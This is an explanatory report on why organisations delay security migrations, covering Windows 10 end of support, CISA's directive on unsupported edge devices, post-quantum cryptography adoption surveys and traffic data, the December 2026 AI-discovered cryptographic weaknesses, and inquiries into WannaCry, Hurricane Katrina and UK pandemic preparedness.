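According to the Dutch trade article *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026), about 97 per cent of the business machines still running Windows 10 can run Windows 11. It therefore argues that most have not been upgraded because nobody scheduled the work, nobody tested the programs or the customer kept putting off the expense. That sounds like procrastination, but some owners may have decided that moving a rarely used computer was not worth the trouble, and a count of machines cannot separate the two groups.

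### The price of more time

Microsoft sells Extended Security Updates, which provide security patches but no new features. A business pays $61 per machine for the first year, $122 for the second and $244 for the third. A business that skips a year must pay for it before buying the next. A firm with 25 old machines would pay $1,525 in the first year and $10,675 over all three.

At these prices, a firm can afford to wait briefly, but a long delay is expensive. Suppose it puts off buying an $800 computer and earns 8 per cent a year on the money. Waiting a year earns it $64, slightly more than the first year's fee. The fee is almost twice that amount in the second year and almost four times in the third. Firms that waited until 2026 also faced higher PC prices, because a memory shortage was raising the average by more than 18 per cent that year. If the existing computer can run Windows 11, the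 upgrade is free and the firm is paying only to postpone the work.

Few organisations seem to have bought the updates. Lansweeper found them on only 14 per cent of the Windows 10 machines in its data, according to Slashdot's *Windows 10 Still Being Used, Often Unpatched and Insecure*, which summarises a report in The Register. Most of the other machines had to be migrated or go without patches, so paid updates cannot explain most of the delay in these organisations.

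There is some evidence that the rising price of updates encourages people to leave Windows 10. Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, attributes the switching mainly to the cost of staying on Windows 10. Windows 10's share on StatCounter fell by 2.4 points in September 2026 and 2.6 in October, just as the first paid year ended for businesses. But those figures include home users, who could still get free updates, and Microsoft had released a new version of Windows 11 at about the same time. Separate monthly counts for businesses that had and had not bought updates would be a much better test.

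Microsoft offered consumers easier terms. They could get the first year of updates by paying $30, backing up their settings to Microsoft's cloud, or spending 1,000 Microsoft reward points. In the European Economic Area, the updates were free. The programme was supposed to end on 13 October 2026, but Microsoft's *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025* now gives the date as 12 October 2027.

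In September 2026 Windows 10 had a share of 21.1 per cent in the Netherlands and 19.5 per cent in Germany, both in the EEA, compared with 27.8 per cent worldwide. The Dutch article suggests that free updates left European consumers with no reason to move, but if the updates had slowed migration greatly, one would expect the two European shares to be higher than the worldwide share. A smaller effect remains possible, because Europeans may replace their computers sooner than people in poorer countries. The summer's lull in migration is weak evidence that free updates slowed it, because the lull began in the spring, before Microsoft announced the extension.

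The extension may do more harm by changing what people expect. Microsoft announced it less than four months before the updates were due to end, so owners now have some reason to think that Microsoft will also postpone the 2027 date. In a reader poll in Okemwa's *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer* (2026), 68 per cent said they would stay on Windows 10 through 2027. Respondents to such a poll are unlikely to be typical, and some may change their minds.

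Extended updates are most useful to an owner who has a plan to replace the old software but must wait for someone else, such as a hospital whose equipment maker has not approved Windows 11. Another year of patches also reduces the danger for an owner with no plan, but it doesn't bring them any closer to replacing the software.

### Which of the remaining machines are exposed

A machine that still runs Windows 10 may be fully patched. In Lansweeper's data, 16.9 per cent of Windows machines ran Windows 10, and 14 per cent of those had extended updates. About 2.4 per cent of all the machines therefore ran Windows 10 with extended updates, and 14.5 per cent ran it without them. Windows Latest mistook the 14 per cent for a share of all PCs and concluded that only about 2 per cent were running a vulnerable system, which understates the share roughly sevenfold.

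The true figure is somewhat below 14.5 per cent, because Microsoft supports some special editions for longer. Microsoft's *Plan for Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 end of support* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the end date for one such edition, which businesses often use in equipment they want to change as little as possible.

The risk to an unsupported computer also depends on how isolated it is. An attacker on the internet will find it hard to reach an old computer that controls a laboratory instrument and connects to nothing else, but an inventory lists it alongside one on which a receptionist opens email all day. Owners' accounts don't reliably distinguish the two, because computers described as offline are often connected, according to the Dutch article. Supported machines can also be unsafe. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected many whose owners had not installed an available patch.

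### Network equipment past its end of support

Owners cannot isolate a firewall or an internet router in the same way, because it has to connect a private network to the outside world. Engineers call such equipment edge devices, a term that also covers the gateways staff use to connect from home. An attacker who takes over an edge device can often get further into the network, and Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* describes unsupported ones as a known target. A joint fact sheet published through IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, warns that attackers working for foreign states use unsupported edge devices to enter networks, stay there and steal data.

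The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an order about these devices on 5 February 2026, according to GuidePoint Security's *What is CISA BOD 26-02?*. Binding Operational Directive 26-02 applies to federal civilian agencies. Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* sets out its deadlines:

| Time allowed | Date | What agencies must do |
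|---|---|---|
| None | February 2026 | Update devices that run unsupported software if their makers offer a supported version |
| 3 months | May 2026 | List their unsupported devices |
| 12 months | February 2027 | Remove devices whose support had already ended |
| 18 months | August 2027 | Replace all the unsupported devices they have identified |
| 24 months | February 2028 | Have a continuous process for finding such devices |

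CISA let agencies delay an otherwise immediate update if it would break an essential function. It also keeps a list of unsupported devices so that agencies don't each have to look up every maker's end-of-support dates.

The directive sets separate deadlines for listing devices and for removing them, which guards against the half-finished projects that O'Donoghue and Rabin described. The Y2K programme had a similar sequence, but its final date could not move, whereas CISA can extend its own deadlines. The first removals are not due until February 2027, so it is too early to judge compliance. CISA had to give agencies another year to remove devices already past their end of support, which suggests that the manufacturers' end-of-support dates had not been enough to get those devices removed.

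Companies do not have to follow the directive, but some face other pressure to replace unsupported systems. Libeer notes that the card industry's rules require supported systems wherever a business handles card data, and that insurers now routinely ask about unsupported systems and may refuse cover. According to Dochy, small firms face fewer compliance demands and are less likely to have insurance that requires them to replace old systems.

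## Post-quantum cryptography: what surveys report and what network traffic shows

In October 2025 more than half of the web traffic that people sent to Cloudflare's network used encryption designed to withstand a quantum computer. Seven months later, according to DigiCert's *The Quantum Execution Gap* (2026), only 7 per cent of surveyed IT managers said that most of their organisation's digital certificates were designed to do so. A few browser makers and network companies could change the encryption of web traffic largely by themselves, but replacing certificates needs work from almost every organisation. Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer able to break existing encryption, but in December 2026 two AI companies announced that they had found weaknesses in existing cryptography without using one.

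### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the most common methods, uses the product of two large prime numbers. Multiplying them is quick, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to recover them from the product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a procedure that would let a quantum computer find the primes quickly.

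Shor's procedure factors a number by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one picks a number such as 7 and divides each of its powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length four. The remainder halfway through is 4, and subtracting and adding 1 gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end, which an ordinary computer can do. Finding the length is the hard part, because the pattern is astronomically long for the 617-digit numbers that many websites use. A quantum computer could find the length without working through the pattern.

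A similar procedure breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common family of public-key methods. Post-quantum cryptography replaces both with methods that nobody knows how to break efficiently, even with a quantum computer. The most important of these use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break such a method, an attacker has to solve problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position.

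Estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need have fallen, as the estimated cost of a SHA-1 collision did. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm calculated that a quantum computer with 20 million qubits, its basic units, could factor a 617-digit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that a machine with fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week. In a memorandum to federal agencies, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, OMB director Vought (2026) wrote that no such machine was yet known to exist but that one might appear in the coming decade.

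### Recorded secrets and Mosca's inequality

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic today, store it and read it once a quantum computer is available. The harm to owners of long-lived secrets may therefore begin years before the machine exists. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, say that adversaries are already collecting traffic for this purpose, but they have not published how much anyone has stored.

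Mosca's inequality expresses this. An organisation is in trouble if

X + Y > Z,

where X is how long its data must stay secret, Y is how long its migration will take and Z is the time until an attack becomes possible. Y is the completion time, and Z is whatever remains of the lead time.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years (X), needs eight years to migrate to new encryption (Y) and has 12 years before a quantum computer can break the old encryption (Z). X + Y is 18, which exceeds Z by six. The last records the hospital sends with the old encryption, in year 8, must stay secret until year 18, but anyone who copied them can read them from year 12. Only records sent in the first two years are safe, because they stop being sensitive by year 12. To protect everything, the hospital would have to finish migrating by year 2, so it should have started six years ago.

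Digital signatures are usually less urgent. GuidePoint Security's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* points out that an attacker can record a secret now and read it later, but has to forge a signature while somebody will still accept it. For a website's certificate, X is therefore close to zero, and the same hospital would have four years to spare.

Long-lived equipment is an exception, because many devices check the signature on each software update against a key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. If the hospital buys such a scanner today and uses it for 15 years, an attacker with a quantum computer could start sending it forged updates in year 12. The hospital can't fix this later by changing its own software, so it has to ask about signatures when it buys the scanner.

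### Nine years from the official warning to the standards

Shor's paper was a warning to specialists, and for two decades few others had reason to act on it. The clearest official warning came in August 2015, when the NSA announced that it would switch its recommended methods to quantum-resistant ones. In late 2016, NIST asked cryptographers around the world to propose replacements. It tested the candidates publicly over several rounds and published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures.

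Organisations had a good reason to wait for the standards. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method that had reached a late round of NIST's competition, in about an hour on a single processor core. A company that had moved to SIKE before the standards were final would have had to move again, like the websites that had switched to RC4. Most buyers therefore could not safely choose a final method for the first nine of the eleven years since the NSA's notice.

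But they could have listed the systems that would need changing. OMB has required federal agencies to list their cryptographic systems and report on them every year since 2023, according to GuidePoint Security. Many companies still have no such list.

### The official deadlines

In June 2026 the American president signed the order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), which set deadlines for the most important civilian systems. Agencies have until the end of 2030 to change key establishment, the process by which two computers agree on a secret key, and until the end of 2031 to change digital signatures. Key establishment comes first, following Mosca's inequality, because changing it protects secrets from being recorded now and decrypted later.

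Vought's memorandum came two days later, although the order had allowed 90 days. HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* describes it as the first federal plan to divide the whole transition into phases. Agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 on planning and inventories, run trials until 2028 and then convert their priority systems. They have until 2035 to convert the rest. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the order had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but it did so only for key establishment in the priority systems.

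National security systems follow separate rules, which NSA (2026) summarised in October. Entrust's *2026 Global State of Post-Quantum and Cryptographic Security Trends* (2026) lists the target dates that British and European authorities have also published. Google has set a target of 2029, and DigiCert reports that Microsoft has since committed to a similar strategy.

| Whose systems | What should change | Date | Source |
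|---|---|---|---|
| US national security | New commercial systems must support quantum-resistant methods | From 2027 | NSA |
| US national security | Old systems that cannot support them must go | 2030 | NSA |
| US civilian agencies, most important systems | Key establishment | End of 2030 | White House |
| US civilian agencies, most important systems | Signatures | End of 2031 | White House |
| US civilian agencies, remaining systems | Everything | 2035 | Vought |
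| UK organisations | Inventory and plan, then priority systems, then the rest | 2028, 2031, 2035 | Entrust |
| EU organisations | High-risk uses, then medium-risk uses | 2030, 2035 | Entrust |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 | Otto |

Meeting these dates does not guarantee safety, because nobody derived them from a known date of attack. Even 2030 would be too late for the hospital in the example to protect all its records.

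The American order may affect private companies through federal purchasing. It directed officials to propose a rule by 19 December 2026 that would require many federal contractors to meet NIST's encryption standards by the end of 2030. A company that wants government contracts would then have a reason to act regardless of its view of quantum computers. The order also directed NIST to speed up its validation of encryption products, where a backlog could delay even buyers who had started on time. It provided no new money, whereas Congress gave agencies emergency funds for Y2K.

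NIST published a further guide in October 2026, when its post-quantum encryption standards were two years old, to help organisations plan how to adopt them (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*).

### What organisations tell surveyors

Propeller Insights questioned 1,001 IT and security decision-makers online for DigiCert in May 2026. Half were in the United States and the rest were split between Britain and Australia. Eighty-seven per cent said their organisations were planning, testing or implementing post-quantum cryptography. Half had assessed the risk and 44 per cent had made an inventory. Only 7 per cent said more than half of their certificates used quantum-safe methods, or hybrids that combine old and new.

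DigiCert (2026) reported in its press release that deployment rose by two percentage points in a year, which implies that it was about 5 per cent in 2025. With random samples of about 1,000 people each year, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The surveys therefore cannot show whether deployment grew slowly or not at all, but they rule out a rapid increase among the kinds of people who answered.

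In the Ponemon Institute's survey for Entrust, published in January 2026, 38 per cent of 4,149 IT and security staff said that their organisations were preparing for the quantum threat, down from 41 per cent a year earlier. Another 29 per cent said that theirs had evaluated its possible effects, and 31 per cent said that theirs had not considered them. The sample sizes that Entrust lists for countries and regions add up to only 2,925, which leaves 1,224 respondents unaccounted for.

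| | DigiCert | Entrust |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,001 | 4,149 |
| Countries | US, UK, Australia | US, UK and Ireland, Canada, German-speaking Europe, Indonesia, Singapore |
| Expect a break within five years | About 50% | 51% |
| Expect a break within ten years | 85% | 75% |
| Active in some way | 87% planning, testing or implementing | 38% preparing |
| Furthest stage reported | 7% have converted most certificates | About 13% are implementing |

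The last Entrust figure is calculated from the 38 per cent who were preparing, a third of whom said they were implementing the new methods. An organisation can start implementing them long before it has converted most of its certificates, so the figure does not contradict DigiCert's 7 per cent.

Different wording probably explains part of the gap between 87 and 38 per cent. A manager who has held one meeting about quantum computers could truthfully report "planning" but might hesitate to call it "preparing". If Entrust had counted organisations that had evaluated the effects, its total would have been 67 per cent. The samples may also differ in ways that neither company describes. The surveys are weak evidence for comparing countries, because Britain had the highest share of organisations calling themselves "leading edge" in DigiCert's survey, at 18 per cent, while Britain and Ireland had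 the lowest share preparing in Entrust's, at 31 per cent.

Both sponsors benefit from reports of an alarming gap between intention and action, because DigiCert issues certificates and sells software for managing them, and Entrust sells a platform for finding and controlling an organisation's keys. The respondents had the opposite incentive, to make their own departments look diligent. Planning is easy to claim, so the 87 per cent is probably too high. The 7 per cent may also be too high, because in late 2025 browsers did not yet accept post-quantum certificates from public authorities. Respondents who said they had converted most of their certificates must have been counting mainly internal ones, unless they misunderstood the question.

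Respondents' forecasts do not fit their actions. Half of DigiCert's respondents expected today's encryption to fail within five years, and the largest group, 39 per cent, thought the switch to post-quantum cryptography would take three to five years. If the switch takes four years and encryption fails in five, any data that must stay secret for more than a year is already at risk. People who believed both figures should have been well into the work. Some may have repeated a forecast they had read without believing it enough to spend money on it. Others may have believed it but failed to get a budget. In Entrust's survey, 39 per cent of respondents named inadequate funding as an obstacle, up from 31 per cent.

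Uncertainty about the standards no longer explains much of the delay. Only 8 per cent of DigiCert's respondents called it the biggest challenge, and 3 per cent did not know where to start. The most common answer, at 26 per cent, was the complexity of old systems. In Entrust's survey, the leading obstacle, mentioned by 41 per cent, was finding out where an organisation uses cryptography. The Defense Department had the same trouble with its computers before Y2K.

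### What connections show

A browser and a website can protect a connection against later decryption without changing the site's certificate. They use a hybrid key exchange, which Vought's memorandum sets out for TLS 1.3:

1. The browser sends the server the public material for two exchanges, one using an elliptic curve and the other using ML-KEM.
2. A server that supports both replies with its own material for each.
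3. Each side calculates two secrets and combines them into the key that encrypts the session.

An attacker has to break both exchanges to recover the key, so a flaw in the new method would leave users with roughly the protection they had before. The browser maker therefore risks little by adding the new method early. If the server does not support the hybrid, the browser can still connect in the old way.

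Cloudflare switched on support for hybrid exchange in 2022, but few connections used it until browsers adopted it. In March 2024, nearly 2 per cent of TLS 1.3 connections to Cloudflare's network had post-quantum protection. Google turned the method on by default in desktop versions of Chrome the next month, Mozilla followed in Firefox later that year, and Apple added it to iPhones in September 2025. By the end of October, Cloudflare reported that the method protected most web traffic from human users. The March 2024 and October 2025 figures cover slightly different traffic, but that difference is much too small to explain the growth.

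Hardly any of those users had chosen post-quantum encryption. Their browsers updated automatically, and Cloudflare changed the server end of the connection for all its customers at once, as hosting companies had done with TLS 1.3, so site owners had little to do either. The share of protected connections could therefore pass 50 per cent while most organisations were still writing plans.

Counts of websites give a lower figure. In June 2025 the security company F5 found that 8.6 per cent of the million most popular sites supported post-quantum key exchange, compared with 42 per cent of the top 100. As with SHA-1, a few busy sites and networks dominate the count of connections. Cloudflare's figure also covers only the connection between the user and Cloudflare. If a customer's own server is older, the connection between Cloudflare and that server may still use the old encryption.

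Non-browser traffic had changed much less when academics measured it. Jakub Sowa and colleagues (2024) studied connections to an American supercomputing centre that used OpenSSH, a program administrators use to control remote computers. Only 6,044 of about 20.6 million connections, or 0.03 per cent, used a post-quantum method, although OpenSSH had preferred one by default since April 2022. The new default had little effect because both computers need a recent version of OpenSSH, and many administrators update it less promptly than Chrome updates itself.

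The network measurements and the surveys are therefore compatible. An organisation's network provider may have added post-quantum protection to most visits to its website, while the organisation has done nothing about its internal databases or backups. Its IT manager would be right to report little progress, even though the protection covers the traffic that an outsider can most easily record.

### Why signatures and internal systems take longer

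Post-quantum signatures are large. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, while a common elliptic-curve signature takes 64. Vought's memorandum gives a lower figure for post-quantum signatures, 1 to 2 kilobytes. A browser opening a website typically receives five signatures and two public keys, which would take up about 14.7 kilobytes with ML-DSA instead of less than half a kilobyte. ML-KEM adds only about 2.3 kilobytes to a connection, so browser makers could introduce it without slowing websites noticeably. In October 2025 Cloudflare announced a test with Google of a more compact kind of certificate.

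Changing certificates also requires more parties to agree than changing key exchange does. Certificate authorities need new signing equipment, auditors need rules for it, and browsers have to recognise the new certificates. As with SHA-1, a site with a new certificate gains little until browsers reject the old kind. With key exchange, two computers that use the new method protect their connection whatever everyone else does.

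A rule change should make the last stage faster. The CA/Browser Forum is reducing the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029, according to Entrust. Website owners will have to automate their renewals, which will let them receive a new kind of certificate within weeks.

Browser makers do not update internal systems. Some of these systems run versions of TLS older than 1.3, which cannot use the hybrid exchange, and federal agencies have until January 2030 to support TLS 1.3. Other programs have one encryption method written into their code, so programmers must find and change each program. Vought told agencies to put the choice of method in a settings file instead, which would let administrators replace a method without a new release of the program. Engineers call this ability cryptographic agility. Only 26 per cent of Entrust's respondents said their organisations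 had fully implemented a strategy for it.

### The announcements of December 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published papers reporting that an unreleased version of its AI model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum methods. The company had shown the papers to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. The Cornell researcher Noah Stephens-Davidowitz said that an actual attack would need a computer "much larger than the observable universe" (Shao, 2026, *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*). Cryptographers still took the work seriously because it contained ideas that were new to them and that they might be able to develop.

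On 2 December the NSA told the owners and makers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that leading AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but it did not name the companies or the methods. It also asked owners to prioritize signatures fixed in hardware, which may be impossible to change after purchase. Otto noted that the advice came 30 days before the new purchasing rule for these systems took effect.

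Other statements followed within hours and differed in tone. The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Tsai (2026) recorded in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to adopt the new methods as soon as possible. Cloudflare's Matthew Prince wrote that he had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. His advice went further than anything the government had said publicly, and his company sells post-quantum protection.

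Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reacted more calmly. Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026) reports that earlier that day the NCSC had said that Anthropic's papers did not threaten post-quantum cryptography and that organisations should keep to the existing timetable. After the American warning, the NCSC called for urgent action but did not change its dates. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) notes that the target for the most important work was still 1 January 2031. By 3 December British officials had confirmed that the undisclosed discovery existed and said that it posed no immediate threat. The two governments' advice conflicts less than it appears to, because the NSA was addressing the owners of military and intelligence systems, while the NCSC was also advising ordinary organisations.

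On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement correcting the mistaken link that many readers, and Otto's report, had made between the NSA's warning and the lattice papers. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses had always existed, had nothing to do with the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

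The companies did not say which algorithms were weak, or how and exactly when their models had found the flaws. They gave no estimate of what an attack would cost. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. Both had expected to take several more years to migrate their own systems. They now aim to finish by mid-2027 and to migrate the most critical systems first.

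Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the week of conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) read the joint statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was imminent. This reading is reasonable, but it rests on the word of the few people who have seen the findings.

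### A danger that came early and by another route

Forecasters had estimated Z, the time until the first successful attack of any kind, mainly by following the progress of quantum computers. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, points out that AI found the new flaws, although they probably affect the same old systems that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace. Forecasters could not have predicted this discovery by counting qubits. A forecast that follows only one kind of attack will tend to overestimate Z.

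If Z for the hospital fell from 12 years to four, even records it sends today would be readable to attackers for the last six of the ten years they must stay secret. Attackers could also forge its signatures for four years before its eight-year migration finished. The four-year value of Z is only an illustration, because outsiders don't know enough to estimate the real one.

The work that organisations had already done remained useful because NIST's new standards rely on different mathematics. A company that had adopted them because of quantum computers was also protected against the flaws that AI had found. This was partly luck, since a practical attack on lattices would instead have exposed the companies that had moved entirely to the new methods. Hybrid exchange combines an old method with a new one and protects the connection unless both are broken. If attackers can break the old method,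 the connection's security depends entirely on the new one, which makes the lattice papers more important.

An organisation's safest early investments are to list where it uses cryptography and to make the methods in its software easy to change, because both help whichever method fails. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature method that does not use lattices, as a fallback, although its signatures are even larger than those of lattice-based methods.

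Waiting to learn more about a threat makes less sense when the companies that know about the flaws are not publishing them. Outsiders can still watch what the informed parties do. Anthropic and OpenAI cut their own timetable from several years to about seven months, and because that is expensive, it is more convincing than a warning alone. The cut also suggests that much of the longer timetable was a choice, at least for two technology companies that can update their own software. A hospital with 15-year-old scanners could not do the same, and neither company has yet shown that it can meet the new date.

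## Public inquiries into failures that had been forecast

Public inquiries can often establish why systems were unprotected, because investigators read internal papers and question the officials involved. Counts of machines and connections usually show only how many were unprotected. Three disasters that someone had forecast in detail led to such inquiries: the WannaCry attack on the English health service in 2017, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Covid-19 pandemic in the United Kingdom. In all three, officials received a warning and mostly believed it, but did not finish the work it called for.

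| | WannaCry | Katrina | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the warning arrive? | Yes | Yes | Yes for ministers, no for many local bodies |
| Did officials believe it? | Partly: hospitals overestimated their readiness | Yes | Yes, for influenza |
| Did they fund the work in time? | Little evidence either way | No | No: staff moved to other work |
| Did anyone check the work? | No | Agencies disagreed about who should do it | A board did, but went a year without meeting |
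| Did the plans address the right threat? | Mostly | Yes | No |

### WannaCry and the English health service

WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer and demands payment. On 12 May 2017 it struck more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, spreading through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services. (Press reports from 2017 give 81, but the audit's revised text of April 2018 gives 80.) The attack locked 34 trusts out of devices, and another 46 had disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 general practices. NHS England estimated that the health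 service cancelled about 19,500 appointments. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the Windows flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited on 12 May. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, sent alerts telling trusts to install it on two dates before the attack: 17 March, eight weeks ahead, and 28 April, two weeks ahead.

The Department of Health and the Cabinet Office had also warned trusts in 2014 that they needed "robust plans" to stop using Windows XP by April 2015. Two years after that date, about 5 per cent of the health service's computers and medical equipment still ran it. Most of the infected devices, however, ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had already patched. Windows 7 ran on more than 90 per cent of NHS devices, so it would have accounted for most infections even if the two systems had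 been equally vulnerable. A trust that had removed every copy of XP but ignored the 2017 alerts would still have been exposed.

Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in and could be updated only by their suppliers, whose support was often poor, according to NHS officials. But trusts could have disconnected those scanners from the rest of the network, and better firewall settings would have kept WannaCry out even where machines had no patch. *NHS cyber attack*, a page by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, quotes Amyas Morse, head of the National Audit Office, as saying that basic security practice could have prevented the attack.

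The main failure was that, before 12 May, the Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether trusts had followed its advice. NHS Digital had carried out 88 voluntary inspections, which no trust had passed, but it could not order those trusts to improve. NHS Digital's own review later concluded that trusts with fairly mature security had mostly followed its guidance, while vulnerable ones had not acted.

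Within hours of the start of the attack, officials set up a check and asked trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 44 per cent of general practices had done so. Some of them may have installed it earlier, and a large hospital with many versions of Windows has a harder job than a doctor's surgery. Still, the weekend's progress suggests that many practices could install the patch within days, and that most of the eight weeks had passed before they started.

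The Department was slow to respond to broader warnings too. It learned from two official reviews in July 2016 that cyber attacks could cut doctors off from patient records. It published its formal response a year later, two months after WannaCry. It had a plan for responding to an attack but had never tested it locally, so trusts did not know whom to tell, and some called the police. With email down, staff sent messages through WhatsApp on their own phones.

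### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Most of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind flood banks called levees. In 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for the city but turned away at the last moment. Louisiana and federal planners began meeting in autumn 1999 to work out what would have happened if it had not turned. They soon realised that a slow hurricane of category 3, the middle of the five-point scale, would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

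Louisiana officials spent more than four years seeking money for a hurricane plan, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the report on Katrina by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. In August 2000 the state asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for the plan, and FEMA did not respond at the time. In October 2001 FEMA paid a contractor $97,000 for preliminary research, but budget problems, staff changes and arguments over the scope of the work delayed the rest. The main funding came through in March 2004.

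FEMA gave a second contractor 53 days to prepare an exercise based on a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam. More than 300 people took part in July 2004. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of the House of Representatives' Select Bipartisan Committee, lists the exercise's assumptions: water would pour over the levees, 300,000 people would not evacuate in time, more than 60,000 would die, and parts of the region would be uninhabitable for over a year.

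Katrina, also a strong category 3 storm, struck on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans. Five months later the city had barely 100,000 residents, down from 470,000. At least 1,100 people died in Louisiana, but Pam's forecast of deaths was more than ten times the actual toll, even if everyone then still missing across the region is counted as dead. Evacuation may explain part of the difference. Over 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before the storm, helped by a plan to reverse inbound traffic lanes. State officials had improved that plan after the exercise.

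Other plans were unfinished. To save money, the organisers had cut six of the exercise's 14 topics, including evacuation before landfall, which they thought earlier studies had covered. They postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Even if a storm like this had only a 1 per cent chance of arriving in any year, one year's expected savings would have covered the $15,000 if the session could reduce the storm's damage by $1.5 million, a tiny fraction of what Katrina cost.

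When planners met again in late July 2005, they said they were "less than 10% done" with planning transport for people. They decided that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be ready 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. New Orleans had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. The contractor sent FEMA a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina came ashore.

According to the Select Bipartisan Committee, a plan of this kind can take up to eight months to write and another six to 12 months to train on, or 14 to 20 months in total. When the money arrived in March 2004, planners had 17 months before the storm. They would have had 60 if FEMA had agreed to the request of August 2000. New Orleans faced the same danger every summer, so not knowing when the storm would come was a reason to start early.

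The half-finished plans did some good. Rescue crews used Pam's method of taking people from flooded houses to the nearest high ground, where others were supposed to collect them and drive them to medical stations. But the plans for transport were unfinished, and for days there was often none, so the crews left people on dry ground without food or water.

Officials also disagreed about who had agreed to do what. The emergency director of Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, understood that FEMA would bring supplies within about three days, and said substantial help took 11 days to arrive. FEMA's deputy coordinator replied that Louisiana had promised detailed plans in six areas and had made progress in only one. The contractor saw the document as a guide that state and local officials were meant to develop further. Because officials had not agreed who was responsible for each task, more money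 alone might not have finished the plans.

The House committee that investigated Hurricane Katrina called it "a failure of initiative" and wrote, "This crisis was not only predictable, it was predicted." It found that the governor and the mayor had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall but did not order a mandatory evacuation of New Orleans until 19 hours before.

One change in FEMA's attitude fits the theory that officials respond to publicity. Its former head of response told Senate investigators that the agency's director became "obsessed with catastrophic events" after visiting Asia following the December 2004 tsunami, and then backed more planning. The risk to New Orleans had not changed. The inquiries did not solve FEMA's problems. Twelve years later, the House Oversight Committee's *Recurring Problems Hinder Federal Disaster Response and Recovery Efforts* (2018), a majority staff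 report, found that the agency still lacked qualified personnel and that communications failures still threatened lives.

### Exercise Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, wrote in its first report that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (*Module 1 report*, 2024). The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. In October 2016, more than 950 people tested the country's readiness in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

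Exercise Cygnus found that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It produced 22 lessons, several about the lack of spare capacity in hospitals and social care. In June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, eight of the 22 were complete. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 items on its own list when the pandemic began.

Hallett describes how the work stalled. A committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 but did not mention the exercise's main finding. The committee never met again, and a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over. The board's work plan left out three things the ministers had asked for: a study of keeping non-essential workers at home, a range of scenarios for different pandemics, and more radical ways to slow transmission. By August 2017 a senior official had warned that the Department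 of Health had not committed enough staff or money. The deadline slipped from early 2018 to early 2019, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

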